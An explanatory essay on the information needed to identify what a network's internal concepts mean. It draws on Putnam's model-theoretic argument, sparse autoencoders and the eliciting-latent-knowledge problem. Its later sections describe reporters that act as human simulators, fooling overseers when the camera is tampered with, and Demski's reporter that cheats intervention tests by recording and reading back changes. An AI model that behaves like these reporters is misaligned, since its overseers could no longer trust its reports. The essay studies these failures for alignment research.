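# How much information it takes to specify what a learned model's internal concepts mean

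## What has to be specified, and what a bit measures

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network is doing in terms that people can understand. Part of this work is identifying which of the network's internal states stand for which human concepts. Training produces these states as long lists of numbers without names, so a developer who wants to read, reward or monitor one must supply information that ties the numbers to the concept. Logicians, learning theorists and interpretability researchers have all studied how much information this requires, and their answers range from a handful of yes/no judgements to more than any amount of data could provide.

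*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, set out what has become the standard example. A diamond lies in a vault full of sensors, locks and other machinery, all operated by an AI system. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage can also look good after a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor forecasts the footage correctly in those cases too, so something in its computation must track the tampering.

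The developer therefore hopes to find an internal state that means "the diamond is in the vault" rather than the one that means "the picture shows a diamond". The two switch on and off together in almost every case that a person can check.

### Activations, features, probes and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer passes on a list of numbers, called its activations, which depend on the input. If the list has 4,096 numbers, the layer's state is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among those numbers. How far the state lies along a direction is a single number, which is high for some inputs and low for others.

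Directions matter because individual neurons make poor units of meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, reports that single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of thing. Much current work assumes instead that a network represents a concept as a direction, and researchers call a direction a "feature" when it seems to correspond to something nameable. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time, because a high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles. The assumption holds for some concepts, but in some models not every concept is a direction.

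A sparse autoencoder finds features without being given any concept to look for. It is a small second network with two layers. The first converts the model's activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and the second rebuilds the activations from the few nonzero entries. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the nonzero entries. The result is a dictionary of directions, a few of which are enough to approximate the model's activations on any one input.

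In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built three such dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest had 33,554,432 entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Entry 31,164,353 responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both pictures and text, although the dictionary was trained only on text. After training, an entry has only a number. People or another language model then name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

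To build a probe, the developer starts with a concept, collects cases and has someone label each one by whether the concept applies. The developer then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier is linear, the result is a direction. For the vault, the developer might use a few thousand clips labelled "in the vault" or "not in the vault" and find a direction that separates the two groups' activations. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, such a probe detects a correlation, and it can succeed on activations that have no effect on the network's output.

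To find out whether a state has an effect, researchers intervene on it. They run the network on "the capital of Italy is", copy some of the resulting activations into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (David Chalmers, 2025) describes a case that combines probing with intervention. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and trained probes to recover the colour of the tile on each square. When researchers altered the network's state so that the probe's output for one square changed from black to white, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. This is better evidence that the state stands for the tile than the probe's output alone.

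### Readings, candidates and bits

A reading is a mapping from a network's internal states to human concepts. The intended reading is the one the developer means. The candidate set is every reading still allowed before a given piece of information arrives. In the vault example the concept is fixed, so a candidate is a choice of which internal state, or function of the internal states, expresses "the diamond is in the vault".

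A bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely candidates, so picking one out of N takes log2 N bits. The course slides *ORIE 4742*, on information theory and Bayesian machine learning, illustrate this with a game of guessing a number from 0 to 63. Six yes/no questions are always enough if each one halves the remaining numbers, starting with "Is it 32 or more?", since log2 64 is 6.

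When the candidates are not equally likely, the number of bits needed to specify one is minus log2 of its prior probability, the probability it had before the evidence came in. A reading that the developer already gives a one in eight chance takes 3 bits to confirm, however many other candidates there are. The prior reduces the information needed only if it is sound. A developer who is confident in the wrong kind of reading, and gives the intended one a chance of one in a million, needs about 20 bits to identify it.

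A yes/no answer carries at most one bit on average, and often much less. In another game in the slides, a player hides a submarine in one square of an eight-by-eight grid. A first shot at a random square hits with probability 1/64. A hit gives 6 bits, but a miss gives only about 0.02, so the average is about 0.12. The average reaches one bit only when the two answers are equally likely. Errors also reduce the information. If a labeller gets one case in ten wrong at random, even a perfectly chosen question yields no more than 0.53 bits. If every remaining candidate gives the same answer in a case, labelling that case yields no information.

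### One concept, three counts

Suppose first that the developer has a dictionary the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, and that one entry expresses the intended concept. The dictionary has 2^25 entries, so naming one takes 25 bits. The number of the Golden Gate Bridge entry, for example, has 25 binary digits. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the entries never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. Excluding those leaves about 11.7 million candidates and reduces the information needed to 23.5 bits.

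That is very little information, but it presupposes that the concept is in the dictionary. Chalmers notes that only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have an entry of their own. Concepts that people want for practical tasks fare worse, and according to Sharkey and colleagues, usually no small set of entries captures them. For instance, dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing a harmful request, while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts had one. If the dictionary has no entry for "the diamond is in the vault", the developer can only use the 25 bits to specify the best of the wrong entries.

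Without a dictionary, a concept could be any direction in a layer of 4,096 numbers. There are infinitely many directions, so counting them requires a tolerance, here 0.1 radian, or a little under six degrees. A direction has 4,095 free numbers, one fewer than the space has dimensions, because its length does not matter. At this tolerance, each free number has roughly ten distinguishable values, which gives about 10^4095 directions. Specifying one of them takes 4,095 × log2(10), or about 13,600 bits. Loosening the tolerance to half a radian reduces this to about 4,100 bits. A wider layer requires more bits. Chalmers puts the width of Claude 3 Sonnet somewhere above 10,000, which would mean more than 33,000 bits at the 0.1 radian tolerance.

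The final case drops the assumption that the concept is a direction. Suppose the developer can see only 20 yes/no values from the network's state, and the concept could be any rule for turning those values into a yes or a no. There are 2^20 combinations of values, and a rule can give either answer for each one, so there are 2^(2^20) possible rules. Specifying one takes 2^20, or 1,048,576, bits. There is no shortcut, because knowing the right answer for every combination but one doesn't determine the answer for the last.

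Yudkowsky (2008), in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, makes the same comparison with an example from a machine-learning textbook. A learner must work out which days are good for tennis from the sky, temperature, humidity and wind, which together allow 24 kinds of day. If a rule can only specify required values for some of these attributes, there are 109 possible rules, and picking one takes under 7 bits. If any set of days can count as a rule, there are 16,777,216, and picking one takes 24 bits, one for each kind of day. With forty yes/no attributes, the restricted learner can manage with 64 examples, provided each one eliminates half the remaining rules, while the unrestricted learner needs over a trillion. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is nearly all inductive bias, the assumptions that exclude hypotheses before any evidence is seen.

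If each label takes thirty seconds and supplies a full bit, 25 bits take under a quarter of an hour, 13,600 take nearly three working weeks, and 1,048,576 take a year without a break. The concept is the same each time, but the candidate set differs. The size of the network is a poor guide to how many bits are needed, since the case that needs the most has by far the fewest numbers in it, 20 against 4,096. To get by with 25 bits instead of a million, a developer has to assume that the network's concepts are directions and that the autoencoder has found the right ones, and those assumptions need support.

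### Bits about the right thing

The bits in the data, the bits in the labels a developer pays for, and the bits that help identify the intended concept are different quantities. A vault camera that records a megabyte a second produces about 700 billion bits in a day, which help train the predictor without requiring any human judgement. Suppose the developer then pays people to label whether the diamond is in the vault in each of 10,000 clips. Those labels provide at most 10,000 bits. But if the camera was working properly in every clip, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the picture shows a diamond" give the same answer every time, so the labels contribute zero bits to the choice between them.

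The residual ambiguity is the number of bits still missing after the developer has used all the evidence of a given kind. Here it is one bit, which one correct label on a clip with a tampered camera would supply. Unfortunately, the clips that could settle the question include the ones that fool the labeller. Christiano and colleagues build their problem on this difficulty. A direct translator answers from what the predictor represents, while a human simulator answers as a human viewer would. The two can match on every training label and differ only where the tampering is too good for people to see. Clips with clumsy tampering do not help, since both answer correctly on them.

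So a developer can have many bits and still lack the one that matters. The bit comes from Shannon's theory of communication, which deliberately leaves out meaning. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver warns that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. A channel's capacity only limits how much it can deliver about a concept, and the hard part is getting bits about the right thing.

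What a system represents can also differ from what is true. Suppose a thief gets the diamond out through a tunnel that nothing in the predictor's computation registers. The vault is empty, but the state for "the diamond is in the vault" stays on. That reading of the state is still correct, because the predictor wrongly represents the diamond as being there. A label records a person's judgement about the vault rather than what the predictor represents, and at best that judgement is true. If the predictor is wrong in 3% of cases, the intended reading will disagree with 3% of perfectly accurate labels, and training a probe on those labels will favour any other function of the activations that corrects the mistakes. Training on mistaken labels also causes errors, because it favours functions that reproduce the labeller's mistakes.

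Training a probe requires accurate labels, and Chalmers points out that researchers have the ground truth for Othello and for small invented worlds but much less often for realistic cases. He also asks what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Most philosophical theories appeal to information (what the state correlates with), to use (what the state goes on to cause), or to both. Probes provide evidence of correlation, and interventions provide evidence of use. Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither information nor use alone gives a complete theory, and that theories of use often leave several interpretations open. If two interpretations fit every correlation and every effect equally well, more evidence of either kind will not separate them, and a developer would need some principled limit on which interpretations count.

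Researchers and philosophers have given three main answers to how much information the developer must supply. The first is that no number of true statements is enough, because some unintended interpretation will always make the same statements true. The second is that the amount needed grows as the system's ontology, the set of concepts in which it represents the world, differs more from ours. The third is that a few bits are enough, because a system that predicts the world well will already have formed most of the concepts people use, and the developer only has to indicate which one is meant.

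## The view that true statements never fix meaning

Suppose a developer had every true statement about the vault, including those no camera could confirm. According to one tradition in logic and philosophy, these statements would still leave open what the word "diamond" refers to. Logicians have proved this for formal languages, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the late 1970s that it holds for science and ordinary speech too.

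### Truth in an interpretation

A formal language has exact rules for building sentences. One for describing the vault might contain the names "Diamond" and "Vault", the relation word "in", and logical words such as "not", "and", "every" and "some". The logical words have fixed meanings, but the names and the relation word have none until someone supplies an interpretation.

An interpretation consists of a collection of objects, which logicians call the domain, an object from the domain for each name, and a set of pairs of objects for each relation word. "Diamond is in Vault" is true in the interpretation if the set for "in" contains the pair whose first member is the object for "Diamond" and whose second is the object for "Vault". "Something is in Vault" is true if at least one object in the domain is the first member of a pair in that set whose second member is the object for "Vault". The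 language is first-order if "every" and "some" range only over objects in the domain, not over sets of objects or relations between them.

This definition doesn't require "Diamond" to stand for a diamond. The domain could be a set of numbers, a box of eggs, or the internal states of a neural network. In the last case, the interpretation is a reading, since it pairs human words with the network's states. The developer's labels are sentences that the reading has to make true. Logicians call an interpretation a "model" of a list of sentences if it makes every sentence on the list true. This sense of the word is unrelated to a machine-learning model.

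### The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem

The Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem introduced unintended interpretations in papers on set theory and arithmetic between 1922 and 1934, as Gaifman (2004), in *Non-standard models in a broader perspective*, recounts. Skolem started from a theorem that Leopold Löwenheim had proved and he had strengthened. If a list of first-order sentences is true in any interpretation, it is also true in one whose domain is countable, meaning that someone could number its objects one, two, three and so on. (The language itself must have only countably many words.)

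This is surprising in set theory. Georg Cantor proved that there are too many real numbers to count, and the axioms of set theory imply a sentence to that effect. Yet if the axioms are true in any interpretation, they are true in a countable one, where the things called "real numbers" are countable too. Cantor's sentence is still true in that interpretation because it rules out only a pairing of the real numbers with the whole numbers inside the domain, and the pairing that exists is outside it.

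Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, asked what else could exclude the countable interpretation. Adding the rest of science doesn't exclude it, because a formal statement of all science is just a longer list of sentences. Adding measurements doesn't either, even if people measure countably many physical quantities, as accurately as they like, at every point of space and time with rational coordinates. A stronger form of the theorem starts from a given interpretation and removes objects until only countably many are left, without changing which of the remaining objects any predicate applies to. The removal can keep everything that anyone has measured, so the smaller interpretation agrees with all the theory and all the data. Putnam argues that statements about what people would have measured don't help either, because the words "would have" also need an interpretation.

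Unintended interpretations can also differ from the intended one on sentences that the list leaves open. Kurt Gödel believed that some sets are not "constructible", meaning that a certain step-by-step procedure never produces them. The standard axioms do not settle whether such sets exist. Putnam proved that any countable collection of real numbers, and therefore any complete record of measurements, fits into an interpretation of the axioms in which every set is constructible. If Gödel was right, that interpretation is wrong, but neither the axioms nor the measurements rule it out.

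The theorem has little direct bearing on a network, because a network has finitely many parts and a list of first-order sentences can state exactly how many. Even with infinite domains, some unintended interpretations are hard to use. Stanley Tennenbaum proved that addition is not computable in any countable unintended interpretation of arithmetic. Putnam's other argument also works on finite domains and needs much less mathematics.

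### Shuffling the objects

Putnam gave the permutation argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), with a proof in the appendix. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates the proof with three words and five objects. The argument starts with an interpretation that makes every sentence on the list true. A permutation then assigns each object in the domain a replacement, using every object as a replacement exactly once. In the new interpretation, each name stands for the replacement of its old object, and each predicate applies to the replacements of the objects it used to apply to.

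"Diamond is in Vault" was true because the pair of objects named by "Diamond" and "Vault" belonged to the set for "in". The replacement pair belongs to the new set, so the sentence is still true. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep their truth values, because the domain contains the same objects as before. The same goes for every sentence in the language, including those nobody has written down.

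For example, suppose four objects, 1, 2, 3 and 4, stand in a ring in that order and are named A, B, C and D, but we don't know which name belongs to which object. The true statements are that A is next to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and that no other pairs are neighbours. There are 24 ways to assign the names, so picking one takes 4.58 bits. One way is to assign A to 1, B to 3, C to 2 and D to 4. "A is next to B" is then false in the ordinary sense of "next to", because objects 1 and 3 are on opposite sides of the ring. But every statement is true if "next to" means the relation that links 1 with 3, 3 with 2, 2 with 4 and 4 with 1. A matching relation exists for each of the 24 assignments, so further statements about neighbours cannot eliminate any of them.

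If the relation is fixed, so that "next to" has to mean actual adjacency in the ring, A can go in any of four places and B in either place beside it, which leaves only one place each for C and D. That gives 8 possible assignments, or 3 bits. Two of those bits specify A's position and the third specifies B's side. Fixing the relation supplies the other 1.58 bits, because four objects can form a ring in three ways and the developer has to pick one.

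An irregular arrangement allows fewer ways to assign names. Suppose three of six objects are linked in a triangle, a fourth is attached to one corner, and the other two form a chain attached to another corner. If the relation isn't fixed, there are 720 ways to assign six names, and specifying one takes 9.49 bits. Fixing the relation leaves only one way, because each object then has a description that fits no other, such as "the corner of the triangle with nothing attached". Beth's definability theorem similarly links whether a word's meaning is fixed to whether the word has a definition.

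If each of the 11.7 million active entries in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had its own name, the same count gives about 258 million bits to specify which name belongs to which entry. A single fixed relation could in principle supply them all. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that almost every large network of points and links has no symmetry, meaning that any reshuffling of the points changes the pattern of links, although a trained network is far from a random one. The developer would also have to know the whole pattern of links among the human concepts and specify which relation in the network it corresponds to.

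That last step is necessary because it isn't enough to require that some relation in the network has the right pattern. The mathematician Max Newman showed why in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we can learn from physics only the structure of the world, not what has that structure. Newman argued that any collection of enough things has any structure you like, because a relation in the logician's sense is just a set of pairs. For example, "Some relation arranges these four objects in a ring" is true of any four objects, so it specifies only their number. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

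Mathematicians can accept this ambiguity because, as Gaifman notes, they count two interpretations with the same structure as the same interpretation. A developer needs to tell them apart, since they may attach the word "diamond" to different parts of the network.

Putnam also extended the argument from actual to possible situations. In his example, as PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* summarises it, "cat" might apply to cherries. The words in "A cat is on a mat" can be reinterpreted differently in different situations. Where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meanings. In all other situations, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks, since no cherry sits on a quark. The sentence is then true in exactly the situations where it was true before,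 so even correct labels for every possible situation would not determine what the individual words refer to.

How much this matters depends on what the reading is used for. A monitor that only reports whether the diamond is in the vault will raise the alarm in the same situations under either reading, but a developer who wants to find and edit the state for "diamond" will go to the wrong place with the wrong reading. For the monitor, the danger is a reading that agrees with the intended one on the labelled cases but differs on others.

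### Training as a search for an interpretation

In *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, Cristian Trout (2022) argues that training can produce either kind of reading. "ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the diamond in the vault. Trout treats the predictor's internal states as the domain, the human teacher's answers as the list of sentences, and the reporter as an interpretation that connects the two. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, then amounts to a search for any interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true.

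Trout grants that the reporter is perfectly honest, meaning it never gives an answer that is false under its own interpretation of the predictor. This guarantee is weak because training can change that interpretation. A translator between two human languages gets corrections from speakers of both, but the reporter gets feedback only from the teacher.

Some of the readings that fit will be scrambled. For example, "diamond" might map onto the predictor's representation of eggs. Training can even favour a wrong reading over the intended one. When a fake diamond fools the teacher, the teacher's answer is false on the intended reading but true on a reading where "diamond" means whatever looks like a diamond on screen.

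A scrambled reading that fits the existing labels also fits everything that follows logically from them, so many of the labels we could add would not test it. This limits the obvious remedy, which is to collect more labels and penalise complicated readings. Trout does accept that chance correlations break down with enough data, and that few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure.

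Another kind of reading can fit any number of labels. It works out what the teacher would answer and then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes the answer true. Trout calls procedures of this kind "Gödelizers", after Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every consistent list of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true. A reporter could learn one of the methods logicians use to build such interpretations. It could even use different interpretations for different questions. Such a reporter passes the test of honesty but is no more useful than a human simulator.

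The case that these readings exist is stronger than the case that training would find them. Trout reports no experiment and, for simplicity, treats the predictor as though it held neat propositions that are either true or false. Building an interpretation to fit the answers also takes computation that a direct translation does not, so a penalty on computation might favour the direct translation. However, Trout expects scrambled readings to become more likely as the predictor grows relative to the list of answers. Newman's point supports this, since a larger set of objects provides more ways to form any required pattern. With no limit on the mapping, a developer could match any network to any algorithm.

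Trout's own proposals supply a different kind of information. One is to train the reporter on interpretability experts' judgements about specified pieces of the network, starting with small pieces and moving to larger ones. Unlike a true sentence alone, an expert's answer is tied to a particular state of the network. In the ring with "next to" fixed, pointing at one object and calling it A reduces the 8 assignments to 2, which no statement about neighbours could do. The proposal depends on experts who can already interpret such pieces, and Trout acknowledges that the field has a long way to go. The reporter would also copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

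The other proposal is to follow each internal term from its origin. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and speakers have passed it on ever since. Someone who knew only how the word is used today might not be able to work this out. Similarly, if researchers know that the next stage of training will teach a network to recognise cats, they can watch for the state that appears, label it, and track it through later changes. The reporter would receive earlier versions of each piece of the network, the earlier readings, and the training data. Trout hopes that people could interpret the whole network while it is still simple and keep up as it grows, but recognises that if its concepts suddenly reorganise, people might lose track of them.

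### Natural properties and "just more theory"

David Lewis thought that Putnam had overlooked a constraint that comes from the world. Any set of things counts as a property in the loosest sense, even a set containing some cats, some cherries and a quark, but only a few sets are natural, meaning that their members really resemble each other. *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen 1997) describes this position as a division of classes into arbitrary and natural ones. For Lewis, the intended interpretation is the one that best combines making most of what people say true with assigning natural properties to their words. Naturalness comes in degrees, and he suggested measuring it by the length of a property's definition in terms of the most basic natural properties.

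In terms of bits, Lewis adds a prior. If actual adjacency already has 90% of the probability among the three ring-shaped relations, confirming it takes 0.15 bits, compared with 1.58 if all three were equally likely.

Putnam answers that proposals of this sort are "just more theory". Suppose a philosopher says that words refer to natural properties, or to whatever causes people to use them. That statement is one more sentence on the list. The shuffle reinterprets "natural", "causes" and "refers" along with everything else, and the statement remains true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* presents Putnam as holding that causality is just another relation open to interpretation.

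Lewis replied that this confuses a constraint with a statement of the constraint. In his view, an interpretation has to assign natural properties to words, and it can't meet that requirement by changing what "natural" means to make the sentence "words refer to natural properties" true. Putnam still objects that nothing explains why reference should obey this constraint and not some other. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, makes the general demand that if an interpretation satisfies every observation and every theoretical requirement, anyone who still calls it unintended must explain what more it would have to satisfy.

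A developer is better placed to give such an account than a philosopher asking how human language gets its meaning, because the developer already speaks a language and can take its meaning for granted. The developer can also impose a constraint without stating it. Adding "the word 'diamond' refers to the state that controls predictions about the diamond" to the teacher's answers would be just more theory, because training could reinterpret "controls". The developer can instead change the state and reject every reading that predicts the wrong consequences, and reinterpreting a word does not help a reading pass this test.

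However, a real constraint can be too weak. Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) proposed judging reporters partly on how well their answers hold up under unannounced changes to the predictor's state. Demski then found a way for a reporter to cheat. When asked to make a change, the reporter records the change in one part of the predictor. It later reads that record and answers as a human would expect in the changed situation, ignoring the rest of the predictor.

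Naturalness has a similar limit. It counts heavily against a reading on which "diamond" means eggs on Tuesdays and cherries otherwise. It does much less to separate "the diamond is in the vault" from "the picture shows a diamond", since both are simple, everyday concepts. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worry about uses the second. So Lewis's reply, if it works, rules out most of the candidates but may not settle the one bit the developer most needs, which is whether the model is reporting on the diamond or on the picture.

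Putnam intended the argument as a reductio of the view that truth is a correspondence between words and a world wholly independent of how people think and speak. He did not conclude that words fail to refer. He gave up that view of truth and explained understanding through verification, so that to understand a sentence is to know what would count as establishing it. This helps little with the vault, where the sentences that matter are true or false in ways the human judge cannot verify.

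### Whether there is any further fact

W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson concluded, more radically, that there is no missing fact that would fix meaning. Haukioja (2017) names Quine's argument, Putnam's, and the sceptical problem about rules that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein as the three central arguments in analytic philosophy about indeterminate reference.

Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since whenever one of these is present the others are too. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one would not settle which meaning is right, because the question uses the local word for "same", and the linguist could keep an unusual translation of "gavagai" by translating that word as "belongs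 with".

Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. He also defended a stronger thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, according to which two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still translate whole sentences in incompatible ways. He thought there would be no fact about which manual was right.

Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles a scientific theory either, and that this is no reason to deny that one manual is correct. Quine answered that translation has a further problem that physics does not, because even the full set of physical facts would fit both manuals, leaving nothing for them to be right or wrong about.

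Davidson accepted the inscrutability of reference and thought it harmless. Suppose that everything has exactly one shadow. A name could refer to a person and "is tall" to tall things, or the name could refer to the person's shadow and "is tall" to the shadows of tall things. Every sentence is true in the same circumstances under both schemes. Davidson compared the choice to recording a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the temperature is the same. He saw reference only as a device for working out when whole sentences are true.

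If Davidson is right, some of the bits in the counts above do not measure missing information. The 24 assignments in the ring, each with its own matching sense of "next to", would be 24 ways of writing down one theory, and there would be no single correct one for a developer to find. Someone who wants to edit a particular state has reason to disagree, because the state's effects depend on where it is in the network. In the case of the thief and the fake diamond, the developer would still have to tell "the diamond is in the vault" from "the picture shows a diamond", because the two are true in different circumstances and so differ in meaning even by Davidson's standard.

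## The view that the cost grows as the system's concepts move away from ours

A correct translation from a network's states into human concepts may exist but be too long for anyone to specify. Researchers who worry about this accept that "the diamond is in the vault" has a definite meaning. They worry that a capable system may sort the world so differently from us that a human concept corresponds only to an enormous function of its internal states, and that this function may get longer as systems improve. Its length is finite for any one system but has no useful upper bound.

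### A goal written in the wrong physics

Ontology identification is the problem of finding human concepts inside a learned model of the world. In a well-known thought experiment, the task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program is assumed to have unlimited computing power, so the only remaining difficulty is saying what diamond is in terms the program can use.

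Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their system represents each atom by a number for its element, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The system's goal is to maximize the number of 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. It then runs experiments, learns nuclear physics and adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model contains no 6s. A person would say that a carbon atom always had six protons in its nucleus, but the system needs a rule that identifies such atoms as 6s, and its original goal doesn't contain one.

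Forbidding the new physics makes the problem worse. If the system can consider only universes of indivisible atoms, the simplest one that fits its experiments may contain a giant computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the system's sensors. The system would then try to make diamond in the nonexistent universe outside the simulation. If the system can instead consider any program that predicts its sensors, it can learn the right physics, but the programmers no longer know where in the program to look for diamonds, because a program can represent the world in any format.

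Having the system ask its programmers isn't enough either. It must first identify them, and if its concept of a programmer also relies on indivisible atoms, it will have as much trouble identifying programmers as it does diamonds. Real systems would probably meet this problem long before they discovered any new physics, because switching to a more efficient representation of diamonds would be enough to break a goal that refers to the old one.

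### Translating between two small models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent changes its model of the world and its goal loses its meaning. One way to avoid a crisis is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejected this because inputs are only a proxy for the things people care about, and the agent may learn to manipulate them. In the vault example, defining the goal by inputs would mean settling for "the picture shows a diamond".

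De Blanc's paper gave an early formal statement of the problem and a method for small cases. Each model has a finite set of hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them after each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method uses two maps, one from the new model's states to the old model's and one back. If the maps are good, the agent can translate its state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as it would have without translating. The sensor readings should also match. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, and the agent then applies the old goal to the new model using the map from new states to old ones.

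De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four places. The agent can step left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then updated to have five places. The best map from ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second place with the old second place, and the new fourth place with the old third. The new middle place has no counterpart, so the map splits it almost evenly between the two inner places of the old corridor. The agent's goal carries over because the map matches the old right-hand end with the new one.

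If each new place had to match exactly one old place, there would be 4^5, or 1,024, possible maps, and picking one would take 10 bits. The structure of the two models determines 9 of those bits. The remaining bit specifies which old place the middle place matches, which makes no difference to this agent. But if the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, de Blanc's map would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, because the old concept doesn't determine whether the middle place counts.

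Translation can take more bits when the new corridor is longer. If the corridor has a thousand places, a map that lists the old counterpart of each one separately takes 2,000 bits, and with a million places it takes two million. A regular pattern would make the map much shorter, since a single rule could cover a whole stretch of corridor. The length of the translation therefore depends on whether the correspondence has a short description, not on the size of the system's model. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is not practical for large models, so we can't infer from it which case to expect.

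### The translator and the simulator

The vault problem concerns answers to questions rather than goals, but it needs the same kind of map. To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones depend directly on which others. Given the values of some variables, one can use the network to calculate probabilities for the rest. The predictor forecasts the video by calculating probabilities for all the variables in its network. The reporter, an additional network, reads those variables and answers questions. People train it on cases simple enough that they can be confident of the answers.

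A direct translator has a function for each human variable that computes its value from the predictor's variables. For instance, a person may think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then reports which of the human locations contains that point. A human simulator reads only the predictor's variables for the video and the actions, then runs the human's network to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

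The simulator has to contain the entire human network and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, even to answer one question. Its length depends only on the human. The translator needs only the functions that connect the two networks. If the predictor is small, these functions are likely to be shorter than a whole model of a human, and a training method that penalises length will favour the translator.

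The functions can get longer as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. A predictor might represent the room as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms or fields, and each finer level of detail could add another layer to the translation. They see no obvious upper bound on its length. They acknowledge that this example can't continue forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity, and they don't think a clean difference in physics is very likely. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the system's representations are neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours and may not look like concepts to us.

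A common way to express a preference for simplicity is to give a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^-L. If the translator is k bits longer than the simulator, the simulator's prior weight is 2^k times the translator's. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes 10,000,000 bits. A translator of 10,000 bits would be overwhelmingly more probable than the simulator, while a translator of 10,000,020 bits would be less probable by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

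Only labels on which the two reporters disagree change this ratio. If these labels are wrong one time in a thousand, each shifts the odds by about 10 bits toward the translator, so about ten would offset the translator being 100 bits longer, and about 100,000 would offset it being a million bits longer. But if the camera fools the labellers in these cases, each of these labels shifts the odds further toward the simulator.

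### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to get labels on which the reporters differ. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. This person knows about the trick, so a reporter that imitates the observers will get some of the labels wrong. But a better simulator can get them right. If a person might exploit any of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, the simulator can check for all of them. It will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

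AI assistants could teach people more physics so that people can label more kinds of attacks. But training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow. If so, the predictor will contain knowledge that its human overseers lack. As a last resort, people could adopt whichever model predicts the video best. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond", and people would again have to look for a translation.

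Another approach is to penalise computation instead of length. The simulator has to work through the human network to answer a question, whereas the translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. This advantage could grow with the predictor, which makes the approach more promising. However, if the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may need a lot of computation just to collect the relevant ones, and the training questions may be easy enough for the simulator to answer with little computation.

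A third proposal is to penalise reporters during training for being compatible with too many predictors. A translator works with only one predictor, because it depends on what particular variables in that predictor stand for, whereas a simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. The simulator can escape the penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers when it detects a different one. This takes few bits if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of physics might, since a few laws can govern a huge number of atoms.

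These counterexamples show that each strategy could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case because they want a method that will work on systems far more capable than today's. Even so, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces simulators in practice.

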